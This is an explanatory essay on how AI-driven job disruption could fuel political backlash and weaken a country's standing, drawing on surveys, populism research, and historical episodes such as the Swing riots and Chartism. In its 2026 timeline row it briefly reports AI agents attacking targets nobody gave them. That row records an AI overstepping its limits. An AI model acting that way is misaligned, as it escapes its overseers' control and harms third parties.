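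One worker in five would refuse to leave their job even for a guaranteed income of 120 per cent of their salary, but most would leave for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, so money would compensate many people for much of the loss. Among workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, those who valued their job for more than the pay showed the sharpest increase in political pessimism. This correlation comes from a single survey, and people who are pessimistic about politics may also be pessimistic about AI.

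People also judge their position against what they expected and what others have. Huntington mentions that American airmen in the Second World War were promoted faster than men in other services but complained more about promotions. An AI boom could similarly leave people who had trained for a profession dissatisfied, even as their incomes rose, if they saw others advance much further.

But AI may not push voters in the same direction as robots did. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, which uses surveys and experiments from Western Europe, finds that people in occupations exposed to AI are less likely to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. Many of these occupations are well paid, and workers in them may expect AI to make them more productive. Their politics could change if AI began to replace them.

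Fear of job losses could also affect politics before many jobs disappear. Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that anxiety about losing work usually matters more politically than the losses themselves. A 2026 study by Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, described in the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, supports this. In survey data from more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries, those who thought AI destroyed more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy and less active in politics.

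That finding is a correlation, so the researchers ran experiments in Britain and the United States. They gave some participants a future scenario in which AI replaced workers and others one in which it created jobs. The first group reported less trust in democratic institutions and less willingness to take part in political decisions about AI. The experiments show that the scenarios caused the difference in stated attitudes, but not that the difference lasted or changed anyone's vote. This withdrawal from politics differs from the angry resistance that Polanyi described. Citizens who withdraw cause a government less trouble, but they also put less pressure on it to help people adjust.

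### What backlash does to an economy

*Populist Leaders and the Economy* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2023) estimates the economic cost of populist governments, using 51 populists identified among the presidents and prime ministers of 60 countries between 1900 and 2020. It counts leaders as populist if they set "the people" against "the elites" and claimed that they alone represented the people. The definition excludes economic policy, which avoids calling leaders populist because their economies did badly.

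To estimate how each country would have fared under a different leader, the researchers compared it with a synthetic twin, a weighted combination of other countries whose economies had followed a similar path until the populist took office. After 15 years, income per head in the populist countries was 10 per cent lower than in their twins, or about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year. In a simpler comparison, the loss was about one point a year, which would add up to roughly 14 per cent over the same period.

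Trade and foreign investment shrank under populist leaders, while debt and inflation tended to rise. Courts and the press lost some of their independence. Populists spent an average of eight years in office over their careers, compared with four for other leaders, and countries that had once had a populist leader were more likely to get another. If a backlash against AI follows this pattern, it could affect policy long after displaced workers have found new jobs.

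Funke and colleagues write that no method for this question is perfect. Many populists take office after an economic crisis, and the crisis might have reduced later growth whoever governed. The researchers also matched some of the twins on past crises, and the result held when they used other scholars' lists of populists. But their main analysis needs data for the 15 years after each populist took office, so it can't include Trump's first term.

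The result is also hard to combine with the studies of robots, because automation moved voters towards the right, while left-wing populists account for most of the measured loss of output. The economy also did worse under right-wing populists, but by less. Multiplying the effect of automation on votes by the average loss of output under populists will therefore probably overstate the damage. Extra votes for populists also don't cause this loss unless the populists gain power or other parties adopt their policies.

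Protest by itself reduces output much less. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Social Unrest* (2021), by Hadzi-Vaskov, Pienknagura and Ricci, three economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), measures unrest using an index that counts press reports. Six quarters after a typical rise in the index, output was 0.2 per cent lower. After the most serious episodes the loss was around 1 per cent, as consumers spent less and factories and service firms produced less. Recessions also cause unrest, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss was due to the unrest itself.

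The gap between 1 per cent and 10 per cent suggests that a country can tolerate a lot of street unrest if its policies stay sound. The larger danger is a backlash that changes how the state is run, which can happen through a peaceful election.

### From slower growth to weakness abroad

Lower output reduces the money available for armed forces and aid, but a government can compensate by spending a larger share of output on them. Suppose a country spends 3 per cent of its output on defence. If output is 10 per cent lower than it would have been, the country has to spend 3.3 per cent to buy the same forces. The share of output that the United States spends on defence has varied by much more than that since the Second World War. A loss of this size doesn't prevent a country from competing, but it makes every other demand on the budget harder to meet.

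Political support may therefore matter more than money. A government that comes to power by attacking the existing order is likely to reopen trade agreements and question alliances, which are part of that order. The decline in trade that Funke and colleagues found is evidence of this. Frequent policy reversals also make it harder to bargain with a rival.

Shapiro goes further and treats weakness abroad as the normal result of backlash, but he supports the claim with history and doesn't test it. His German example partly contradicts him. The Nazi government destroyed German democracy, yet it rearmed quickly and conquered much of Europe before it lost the war. An illiberal government can raise a country's military power for some years by forcing sacrifices that a democratic one couldn't ask for. Shapiro's argument is more convincing for a country like the United States, which loses more when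 its politics become erratic because its strength depends on voluntary allies, foreign talent and private investment.

### How far the chain had started by late 2026

Predictions of disruption often start from estimates of how many jobs are exposed to AI, meaning that AI can do or assist with some of their tasks. The IMF estimated in January 2024 that AI would affect about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies, and that about half of those jobs could end up with lower pay or fewer openings. Workers in exposed jobs won't necessarily be dismissed, and AI can make some of them more valuable.

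Actual job losses have been much harder to find. In early 2026, Granulo, one of the researchers in the University of Vienna study, described AI's impact on the labour market as "still limited". In November, Jacobs still treated a large shock to employment as a possibility.

The strongest sign of harm is among people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work since generative AI came into wide use. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. The comparison accounts for shocks that hit a whole firm at once, but it can't rule out every other cause, such as technology companies' heavy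 hiring during the pandemic or the rise in interest rates at about the time chatbots appeared.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on workers' earnings or hours in Denmark. The study combined surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI with official data on their pay and hours. Many of the workers used chatbots, often with their employer's encouragement, but the estimates rule out an average change of more than 1 per cent in either direction.

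The two findings are compatible. If people aged 22 to 25 hold 8 per cent of the jobs in an occupation and their employment falls by 13 per cent, that alone lowers total employment by about 1 per cent. An average could easily hide a loss that matters a great deal to those young people. Denmark also has different labour laws and a stronger welfare state. Neither study covers the AI agents of 2026, which can do far longer tasks than the chatbots of 2024, so they provide little evidence about what happens next.

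A shortage of junior jobs could do political damage even if total employment holds up. Shapiro points to law firms and consultancies that use AI for the document review and basic research that trainees used to learn from. Graduates who can't get a first job have paid for an education and lost the career it was supposed to lead to. In Olson's terms, they were raised for one class and ended up in another. But firms may redesign junior jobs instead of abolishing them, because they will eventually need experienced people.

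#### Who gets the gains

Workers as a group can fall behind even if few lose their jobs. Suppose AI raises a country's output from 100 to 110, while the share that goes to workers falls from 60 to 55 per cent. Workers' income rises by less than 1 per cent, from 60 to 60.5, while owners' income rises by about 24 per cent, from 40 to 49.5. Economic statistics would show rapid growth, but most people would hardly notice any improvement.

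Something like this happened in Britain between 1780 and 1840, when output per worker grew by 46 per cent and real wages by only 14 per cent, according to figures that Frey and colleagues cite. They also show that labour's share of American income fell after 1980 along nearly the same path as the British share two centuries earlier. Generative AI came too late to have caused most of that fall. Shapiro expects AI to make it worse, because the firms that control data and computing power can keep much of the value. That is plausible if a few companies dominate, but competition between AI developers, including Chinese ones that give their models away, could pass more of the gains to customers.

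#### What the public thinks

Opinions about AI vary widely between countries. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, one of the highest shares in the survey, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans. South Korea is a democracy, so censorship can't explain every such difference, though Chinese optimism about AI may partly reflect what people feel free to tell pollsters.

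Public worry about AI doesn't always lead to backlash, because people who dislike AI may care more about prices, health care or immigration when they vote. Leicht expects the effect to differ by party in the United States. Professionals in Democratic cities may be the first to feel threatened, which would push Democrats to act, while Republicans could dismiss the losses as other people's problem. If so, AI policy could swing with each change of government. If both parties were concerned, the rules would be tighter but more predictable.

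#### Opposition to data centres

The clearest backlash so far is against data centres, and it has little to do with lost jobs. Residents bear the noise and the demand for electricity and water, while most of the benefits go to users and shareholders elsewhere. A finished data centre also employs few people for its size.

Opposition to data centres has come from both parties. In a 2025 report, Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks these disputes, counted 142 activist groups in 24 states. Of the officials who had spoken against projects, 55 per cent were Republicans and 45 per cent Democrats. Data Center Watch later counted 48 projects as blocked or delayed in 2025, though the delayed ones may still go ahead.

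Still, this resistance affects strategic advantage more directly than a fall in graduate hiring does. Computing power is the largest American advantage over China, and local opponents can slow its growth without winning a national election. They can use planning hearings and county votes even when Washington refuses to regulate AI and opposes state AI laws, as Trump did in a December 2025 executive order. Shapiro observes, with tariffs and borders in mind, that people who can't control a market directly use whatever means of control they have left. His point applies equally well to local opponents who try to block building permits.

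Noise and higher electricity prices may be easier to deal with than lost careers. Developers can pay for their own power stations or compensate local residents, and a government can require them to. A dispute over whether people's skills are still useful is harder to settle.

### Unequal but stable countries

Many unequal countries are stable, which is the main objection to this argument. The United States has been much more unequal than Europe for decades, and in that time it has built the world's leading AI industry. In Huntington's figures for 18 countries, the correlation between income inequality and deaths from political violence was only 0.34. With so few countries, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in six. The correlation was stronger for unequal land ownership, at about 0.7 in farming countries, where people had few other ways to make a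 living.

These figures make it unlikely that inequality in itself brings a country down, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that sudden losses do. People may tolerate great inequality they grew up with and still revolt when they lose a position they had counted on. The European robot study fits this explanation better than one based on inequality, because it found the reaction among those most vulnerable to the change. A stable but unequal country could therefore still be at risk if AI quickly left many of its people worse off.

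AI might also reduce inequality. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,179 customer-support agents whose company was introducing an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 14 per cent more problems an hour on average. New and less skilled agents improved by 34 per cent, while the most experienced hardly improved. The assistant seems to have spread the best agents' methods to the others.

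The same result could also mean fewer jobs. If agents handle 14 per cent more problems an hour and the number of problems stays the same, a call centre needs about 12 per cent fewer agents. Those who lose their jobs may be much worse off, even though the remaining agents become more equal. Experienced agents may also find it harder to get higher pay when a novice with an AI assistant can do nearly as well. How well the AI helps agents will no longer matter once it can answer customers by itself.

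Lower prices could help everyone, including people who never use AI at work. If a household spends 20 per cent of its budget on services whose price AI cuts in half, its cost of living falls by 10 per cent. That would make up for a pay cut of about the same size, but not for losing a job. Households would also gain little if legal advice became cheaper but their biggest expenses, such as rent, kept rising.

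AI could instead mainly reduce the incomes of lawyers, programmers and managers. Measured inequality would then fall, since these people earn more than average, but politics might become more turbulent. Professionals vote, have money to spend on campaigns, and know how institutions work. Huntington thought that educated people made more demands on government than uneducated people, and that their discontent was more likely to spread. Lawyers and doctors could press for rules that reserve work for qualified humans. Such rules would protect their status and slow the adoption of AI in their fields. The country would then lose some of the economic gains from its lead, even without visible disorder.

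## What history shows about technical leaders and their societies

It takes decades to find out whether social disruption makes a country lose its place among the great powers. AI is too new to provide that evidence, so the case for putting society before technology depends on earlier technological revolutions. Michael Mazarr's research at RAND is the broadest recent attempt to learn from them. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studied long-term competition with rivals, paid for it. Mazarr told the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, that the office's director suspected growth, productivity and technical progress all came from more basic features of a society.

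### How RAND arrived at seven qualities

*The Sources of Societal Competitiveness* (Mazarr, 2022) reports the results of the first 15 months of research. The researchers began by listing the causes that historians and economists had proposed for the rise and fall of nations. Some had stressed a single cause, such as institutions or access to energy, and others had stressed ideas and culture. With help from about eight outside historians, the team looked for these causes in 12 cases, from ancient Rome to the present-day United States. It dropped some causes, merged others, and then searched for modern research on the rest, such as studies of whether inequality slows growth.

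Seven qualities remained. Mazarr also gave a provisional view of how the United States was doing on each.

| Quality | What it means | The United States in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| National ambition and will | A drive to achieve and a sense of national destiny | Faith in the national project is weakening |
| Unified national identity | Loyalty to a shared nation | Polarisation is growing |
| Shared opportunity | People can use their talents whatever their class, sex or race | Social mobility has slowed and inequality is rising |
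| An active state | An energetic, competent government that doesn't try to control everything | Research spending is strong, but deadlock is common |
| Effective institutions | Public and private bodies that do their jobs well | Still effective by world standards, but losing legitimacy |
| A learning and adapting society | An appetite for new ideas and a willingness to act on them | High but stagnating, with a polluted information environment |
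| Competitive diversity and pluralism | Many kinds of people and several centres of authority | Resilient, but the country learns too little from local experiments |

Mazarr was most worried about ambition, identity, opportunity and learning. The study didn't rate China in the same way, so it can't show which country was ahead.

Too much of a quality can do harm. Ambition can lead to overreach, a strong identity can become a rigid orthodoxy, and an active state can stifle the businesses it means to help. Mazarr thinks the qualities work best together, and that a country also needs an elite that serves the public instead of enriching itself. He accepts that geography, population and sound public finances matter too.

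### What AI could do to these qualities

In January 2026 Mazarr applied this framework to AI in RAND's *A New Age of Nations*, the longer study behind his podcast interview. The study recommends teaching AI skills to officials and the public, improving the information environment, cutting bureaucracy, and supporting uses of AI that widen opportunity, according to RAND's *AI and Global Power* (2026).

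Mazarr expects that AI could strengthen or weaken most of the qualities, including national ambition. When DeepSeek's model came close to the leading American models, Chinese writers took it as proof that their country's scientific hopes were coming true. People who see AI improve their firms and their children's schooling may also become more ambitious. But people may stop trying if they expect AI to take their jobs, or if they get used to letting it think for them, which researchers call cognitive offloading. Mazarr warned on RAND's podcast that AI could make a small group very powerful, and the country stronger by some measures, while everyone else lost their drive.

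AI could also either expand or reduce shared opportunity. A person who can't afford a lawyer might use it to challenge a decision by a local government office. But if AI takes over the jobs that used to help people move up, they may conclude that they can no longer get ahead.

In Mazarr's view, national identity and trust seem more likely to suffer because AI is arriving in an already divided society. Most people can't see how it works, and many feel that others are forcing it on them. He compares this with the Brexit campaign in Britain, whose slogan was "take back control". A rival explanation is that people resent particular harms, such as a lost job, and would accept a technology they didn't understand if it worked well for them, just as people drive cars though few can explain how the engine is controlled.

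These mechanisms are plausible, but nobody has measured their effect on national power, so the framework's value depends on how well it explains past technological revolutions.

### Britain and France

Mazarr's main example is the industrial revolution. French scientists were as advanced as British ones in many fields, but Britain industrialised first. He credits British society, which welcomed entrepreneurs, had private capital to invest in them, and had networks of engineers who experimented with new machines. Jeffrey Ding's account of British mechanics supports the point about engineers.

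The difference in results was large. Mazarr, Dale-Huang and Sargent (2024), in *The Emerging Competitive Paradigm*, cite the historian Paul Kennedy's figures for industrialisation, on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100. In 1880, Britain scored 87, the United States 38, France 28 and Germany 25. Britain's share of world manufacturing had risen from 1.9 per cent in 1750 to 22.9 per cent. (The paper calls these shares of GDP, but Kennedy's figures are for manufacturing.)

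Britain also differed from France in having cheap coal and high wages, which made it more profitable to replace workers with machines. The British navy cut off much of France's overseas trade during the wars of 1793 to 1815. Between 1789 and 1870, France went through several monarchies, two empires and two republics, and began a third republic, while Britain kept its Parliament and changed the rules for electing it. That contrast fits the idea that stability matters, but political turmoil can't have caused the whole gap, because Britain was already ahead in steam power before the French Revolution.

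British society did not keep its advantage either. Mazarr and colleagues describe how Britain fell behind when large-scale industry and mass production replaced the small entrepreneurial firms of the early period. They conclude that each era rewards a different mix of strengths, which they call a competitive paradigm, and that great powers usually fail to adapt when the paradigm changes. Their other examples include Imperial Spain, the Ottoman Empire and Austria-Hungary. If such failure is normal, a country facing AI only needs to adapt better than its rivals.

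### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union is the clearest case of a country that excelled in some technologies but whose society couldn't keep up. It launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first human into space in 1961, and it matched the United States in nuclear weapons. Mazarr recalls that in the 1950s many people thought it was overtaking the West in basic science. But its planned economy was bad at turning inventions into better products, and it fell further behind when computers became important. By the 1980s fewer of its citizens believed in the system, and in 1991 the state broke up.

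Technology didn't save the Soviet Union, and its collapse suggests that a country can be quiet without being stable. Open protest was rare there for most of the time from the early 1960s to the late 1980s. During those years the United States had urban riots, mass protests against the Vietnam War and a president who resigned. The Soviet government had suppressed the complaints that might have warned it about its problems. When Mikhail Gorbachev relaxed the controls, discontent that had built up for decades came out within a few years.

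Other causes of the Soviet collapse make the lesson less clear. The Soviet economy was never much more than half the size of the American one, so matching American military spending took a far larger share of it. The price of oil, its main export, collapsed in 1986. The Soviet Union also remained a superpower for more than 40 years despite these weaknesses, longer than most AI forecasts extend.

### Riots in the leading country

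Britain led the world in technology through decades of serious unrest. From 1811 the Luddites, textile workers in the Midlands and the north, broke machines they blamed for low wages and lost work. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and at the height of the trouble the government used about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites. Britain still won the war it was fighting against Napoleon at the time.

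Economic historians have measured a later episode, the Captain Swing riots, more precisely. The riots began in Kent in August 1830 and were named after an invented leader whose signature appeared on threatening letters. They were the largest wave of unrest in English history, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on authorities across 45 counties. Rioters mainly targeted threshing machines. Farm labourers had earned up to half their winter income by beating grain from its husks by hand. A horse-powered machine let one worker do the job of five, and a water-powered machine let one do the job of ten.

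Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched 60 regional newspapers and farm surveys for references to threshing machines, and compared 9,674 parishes. The probability of a riot was 26.1 per cent in parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 per cent in parishes without one. They also report winter unemployment of 7.6 per cent where the machines had spread and 5.5 per cent elsewhere. Average winter unemployment in their table is 12.8 per cent, so these two figures probably measure the rise in unemployment from summer to winter. Summer unemployment was no higher in places with machines, which makes sense because threshing was winter work.

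Something else might have caused both the machines and the riots, and farmers who feared a riot may have decided against buying a machine. The researchers therefore used soil types to predict where the machines went. Wheat was the only crop that early machines could thresh at a profit, and soil affected how much wheat a parish grew. Parishes with soil suited to wheat had more machines and more riots.

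This is good evidence that the machines caused unrest, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The soil method gives about 6.4 riots for each of the roughly 600 recorded machines, or 3,800 in total, which is more than took place. The margin of error runs from about 1,900 to 5,700. Bad harvests and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed.

How much unrest a machine caused depended on what other ways labourers had to make a living. Machines led to more riots where landowners had enclosed common land, because labourers there had little to live on except wages. Parishes near manufacturing towns had fewer riots, probably because people could leave for factory work. Roughly three quarters of the parishes with a machine had no riot. Voth told the American Economic Association that the more jobs technology destroys, the more important it becomes to have a welfare system that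 compensates the losers. England already had such a system, the Poor Laws, but it was under strain by 1830.

Riots may also have slowed the technology down. *Rage Against the Machines*, a 2017 working paper version of the study, reported that technology adoption and patenting rates fell for decades in the areas that rioted. The published article's abstract omits this, so the finding is less secure. If it is right, the backlash did lasting economic damage, but in farming districts that contributed little to Britain's industrial lead.

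### How Britain contained the unrest

Repression worked fastest. Army units put down the Swing riots within months, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The authorities hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia. They could do this because soldiers followed orders and the courts kept operating.

Force didn't remove the grievances. In 1838 the Chartists, a mass movement, began to demand the vote for all men, a secret ballot and other reforms. Soldiers killed about 20 of them at Newport the following year. Parliament rejected all three of their petitions, including one in 1842 that had more than three million signatures by their own count.

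Emigration eased some of the pressure. More than ten million people left the United Kingdom between 1815 and 1914, mostly for North America and Australasia. Many were fleeing famine and poverty in Ireland, then part of the country, so machines were only one reason for the emigration. Others moved from the countryside to British factory towns, and Caprettini and Voth found that having this option reduced rioting.

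Reform took much longer. Caprettini and Voth cite work by Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck that links the Swing riots to the institutional reforms that followed. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to more middle-class men, and a law of 1833 restricted child labour in textile mills, with inspectors to enforce it. In 1847 Parliament limited the working day for women and young people to ten hours. Many urban workers got the vote in 1867, and trade unions became fully legal in the 1870s. Farm labourers like the Swing rioters had to wait for the vote until 1884, 54 years after the riots. By 1918, five of the Chartists' six demands were law.

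Mazarr considers 50 to 75 years of reform essential to Britain's success. He thinks it worked because popular activists found allies among aristocrats and well-known cultural figures, so pressure came from several directions at once. But real wages, after lagging far behind output until about 1840, also began to grow much faster, which would have calmed people under almost any government. Historians can't say how much of the later peace was due to better laws and how much to better pay. Britain became the leading industrial power before most of the reforms, so they can't explain its rise, though they may explain how it stayed governable afterwards.

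### The United States after the Civil War

America's rise was at least as violent. In 1877 a railway strike against wage cuts spread across much of the country, and about 100 people died before federal troops and state militias ended it. In 1892 strikers fought a gun battle with private guards at a steelworks in Homestead, Pennsylvania. Two years later President Grover Cleveland sent the army to break the Pullman strike, which had stopped much of the country's rail traffic.

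These conflicts didn't stop the economy from growing. In Kennedy's figures, the American share of world manufacturing rose from about 15 per cent in 1880 to 24 per cent in 1900, well above Britain's 18.5 per cent. Employers kept installing new machines, often over the objections of skilled workers whose trades the machines replaced. Many people could move to western land or find work in new industries. Nearly 12 million immigrants arrived between 1870 and 1900, some of them from Britain and Ireland.

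The American record also counts against a strict reading of shared opportunity. Southern states took the vote away from most Black citizens in these decades, and Congress barred Chinese labourers in 1882. Mazarr could reply that the United States still offered more opportunity than its European rivals, and that it would have been stronger without these exclusions. Both may be true, but shared opportunity is then a matter of degree, and the study has no scale for comparing countries.

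### How much the cases prove

Mazarr has acknowledged this weakness, telling the Niskanen Center that the final list is "somewhat subjective" and that the historical data were too poor for an index. The 2022 study describes its causal links as consistent patterns, not precise laws. Mazarr and his colleagues present their later account of national adaptation as a hypothesis.

Hindsight is a bigger problem, because it can change how writers judge a society. In the 1980s many Western writers admired Japan's cohesion and the close ties between its government and its firms. After its economy stalled, others blamed the same features for making the country rigid. A historian who describes Victorian Britain as confident and unified may also be influenced by hindsight. The Chartists had little confidence in Britain's institutions, and most of Ireland left the United Kingdom in 1922.

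The method makes this worse. The researchers took their candidate qualities from books that explained why certain countries had succeeded, then looked for those qualities in famous cases, many of which the same books discuss. They also included failures such as the Ottoman Empire, but the study has only 12 cases. If each of seven qualities is simply present or absent, there are 128 possible combinations, so many different lists of qualities would fit the cases.

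The idea of balance also makes the theory hard to refute, because it can attribute any empire's decline to either too much ambition or too little. To avoid this, the researchers would have to specify the right amount in advance.

Success can also produce the qualities that are supposed to explain it, since a richer country can afford better schools and gives its citizens more to be proud of. Modern growth statistics help separate cause from effect, but some figures in the 2022 study are hard to believe, such as its estimate that greater social mobility could improve growth by 2 to 4 per cent a year. If that means percentage points, it would double or triple the usual American growth rate.

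In a fairer test, historians would rate countries using only documents written before a certain date, with the names removed where possible, and the ratings would then be compared with the countries' later success. Mazarr's ratings of the United States could serve as one such forecast. In 2022 he found it slipping in most respects, and four years later it still leads in AI. This is weak evidence for or against a theory of long-term success, but it suggests that the seven qualities are a poor guide to which country will have the best technology a few years from now.

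### Unrest and breakdown

The cases support the narrower claim that a technical leader can go through decades of riots and strikes and still gain power, as long as its government can still raise taxes, enforce the law and rely on its army. To stay in the lead, it probably also has to change the conditions people are protesting about, though the evidence for that is weaker.

In February 1848, crowds in Paris demanded political reform, much of the National Guard refused to defend the king, and the monarchy fell within three days. In April, the Chartists held a huge meeting in London to present their last great petition. The government brought in soldiers and tens of thousands of volunteer constables, who stayed loyal, and the crowd went home. Public anger was widespread in both countries, but only the French state lost the support of the people it needed to enforce its decisions.

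Even a breakdown doesn't always end a country's rise. Eleven American states left the Union in 1860 and 1861, and more than 600,000 soldiers died in the war that followed. Within 35 years of the war's end, the United States was the world's largest manufacturer. It had time to recover because it had no strong rival on its borders and because the technologies of the period took decades to spread.

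## How quickly democracies adjust

Britain's farm labourers got the vote 54 years after they rioted over threshing machines. If AI spreads through the economy in ten years, a democracy will have to adjust much faster than that. Adjusting requires noticing the harm, agreeing on a remedy, passing a law, funding it and carrying it out.

The Great Depression shows how long a democracy can take to adjust. The American stock market crashed in October 1929, and voters removed President Herbert Hoover three years later. In June 1933 Congress passed a law to raise wages and prices, but the Supreme Court struck it down in May 1935. That August, Congress passed the Social Security Act, which created old-age pensions and a national system of unemployment insurance. The payroll tax for the pensions began in 1937, and the first monthly pension went out in January 1940, more than ten years after the crash.

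In 2020 the United States responded to Covid-19 within weeks. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March, the president signed a relief law of about $2 trillion on 27 March, and money began to reach bank accounts in mid-April. It helped that the harm was obvious, that few people blamed the unemployed for it, and that the government already had tax records and unemployment offices. Even so, Congress added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits because many states' computers were too old to calculate a percentage of each person's pay.

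AI job losses will probably resemble the Depression more than the pandemic in the early steps, because they may come gradually and have several possible causes. But a government that set up its programmes in advance could complete the later steps as fast as governments did in 2020.

### Where the time goes

The first harm from AI seems to be that firms hire fewer graduates, which official statistics are bad at detecting. A firm that lays off 500 people makes the news, but nobody records the graduates it would have hired without AI. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make large employers report layoffs due to AI, but employers may not know how many there are, or may prefer not to say.

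Democracies have an advantage at this step because researchers and journalists can publish bad news. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no working democracy with a free press has had a major famine, because newspapers report the first deaths and a government that ignores them can expect to lose the next election. A shortage of junior jobs is less visible than a famine, so press coverage may take longer to force a response.

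Legislation is slow because many people can block it. A bill in the US Congress needs a majority in the House of Representatives, usually 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. A court may still strike it down after that. Political scientists call these obstacles veto points. Elections interrupt the work every two years, though they can also push legislators to act. In a federal system, states can obstruct a policy, but they can also act while Congress is stuck. Wisconsin passed an unemployment insurance law in 1932, three years before the federal one.

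Veto points also protect a law once it has passed, because its opponents need as many votes to repeal it. A president can avoid Congress by issuing an executive order, but the next president can cancel it just as easily. Joe Biden signed an order on AI safety in October 2023, and Donald Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

Democracies can ask a lot of their citizens once the public agrees on a purpose. During the Second World War, the number of Americans paying income tax rose from about 4 million in 1939 to more than 40 million in 1945. A government that wanted to tax people who gain from AI to support those who lose from it would need similar consent, but without a war to build public support.

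### Democracy and growth

A one-party state can skip many of these steps. ProMarket (2018) quotes the columnist Thomas Friedman as saying that the ruling party "can just impose the politically difficult but critically important policies". If that were a large advantage, countries should do worse economically after they become democracies.

Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, found the opposite. They studied 184 countries between 1960 and 2010, including 122 switches to democracy and 71 away from it. Dictatorships often fall during a recession, so a simple comparison would make democracy look worse for growth than it is. After allowing for this, they estimate that democracy raises income per head by about 20 per cent in the long run. In a working-paper version (2014), they attribute the gain to more investment and schooling, economic reform, better public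 services and less social unrest.

Democracy's economic benefit comes slowly. Acemoglu told MIT News, in *Study*, that new democracies are not noticeably richer than non-democracies after five or six years, but are a little richer after 10 to 15 and about 20 per cent richer after 25.

Other economists get very different results from the same data. Pesaran and Smith (2026), in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, object that the original method assumes all countries share one underlying growth trend. When they let each country have its own, the long-run effect fell from 21 per cent to between 4 and 6 per cent. The reason is visible in how both teams calculate it:

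long-run effect = yearly boost from democracy ÷ share of the gap that closes each year

The gap is the distance between a country's actual income and the path it is heading for. If it closes slowly, small yearly boosts have a long time to accumulate. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate a boost of 0.787 per cent and a closing rate of 3.7 per cent a year, which gives a long-run gain of about 21 per cent (0.787 / 0.037). In one of Pesaran and Smith's versions, the boost is slightly larger, at 0.947 per cent, but the gap closes at 16.4 per cent a year, so the long-run gain is only about 5.8 per cent (0.947 / 0.164). Pesaran and Smith's figures imply that democracy does less for growth than Acemoglu and colleagues estimate, but that most of the effect arrives within a decade. The margin of error for the 5.8 per cent estimate runs from about −1 to 13 per cent, so democracy might have no effect.

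Chen, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2019), in *Mastering Panel 'Metrics*, corrected a different statistical bias in the original study and found an effect substantially larger than 20 per cent. Their correction doesn't answer Pesaran and Smith's objection, because they kept the original model.

The strongest evidence against democracy comes from this century. Narita and Sudo (2021), in *The Curse of Democracy*, estimate that between 2001 and 2019 a country one standard deviation more democratic than another grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly, because of lower investment and trade. They put the United States three standard deviations above China, which implies a difference of 6 points a year. That would account for nearly the whole gap between Chinese and American growth in those years, leaving little to be explained by China starting much poorer and being able to copy what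 richer countries had invented. They report that controlling for initial income hardly changed their result. To isolate the effect of democracy, they used historical influences on it, such as death rates among European colonists, but acknowledge that none of these is ideal.

One analysis of the pandemic found that democracies had more recorded Covid-19 deaths in 2020, though some governments may have misreported their numbers. The main reason seems to be that democracies' early measures were weaker and narrower, not that they came later. A democracy could likewise respond to AI quickly but do too little.

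All these studies compare whole political systems over many years, and most countries that switched systems were poor or middle-income. The studies are a reason to doubt that democracy is a serious handicap in general, but they can't show how fast an old, rich democracy would respond to AI.

### Two timelines since 2023

The laws that governments have written for AI have moved much more slowly than AI itself.

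| Year | AI systems | Laws |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 (March) | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act (December) |
| 2024 | OpenAI releases o1 (September) | Colorado passes a broad AI law (May); the EU publishes the AI Act (July) |
| 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 (January); OpenAI releases GPT-5 (August) | The EU's first bans apply (February); its rules for general-purpose models apply (August); California requires safety plans from leading developers (September) |
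| 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview finds old flaws in widely used software (spring); OpenAI's agents attack targets nobody gave them (July) | The EU postpones its high-risk rules; Congress debates a national law without passing one |
| 2027–28 | | The EU's high-risk rules apply (December 2027 and August 2028) |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the Council and Parliament had to add a chapter on models of that kind during negotiations. The Act's strictest duties, which apply to high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment adopted in mid-2026, moved most of these duties to December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. The full Act will therefore apply about seven years after it was proposed.

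The delay came in implementing the law. Companies can show that they comply by following technical standards, which the Commission requested from Europe's standards bodies in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it has since updated, those bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard in October 2026. The first standard therefore took 41 months, compared with the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The amendment also added new prohibitions, which took effect about six months after it was adopted. Bans can start sooner because companies don't need a technical standard to stop doing something.

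Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the EU gave companies more time to meet rules it should have rewritten.

In the United States, the main dispute is over whether the states or the federal government should regulate AI. Abiri describes how OpenAI and Google asked the federal government to override state AI laws, with OpenAI warning that a "patchwork" of rules would slow innovation. In May 2025 the House voted for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate removed it 99 to 1. Colorado then delayed the start of its own AI law.

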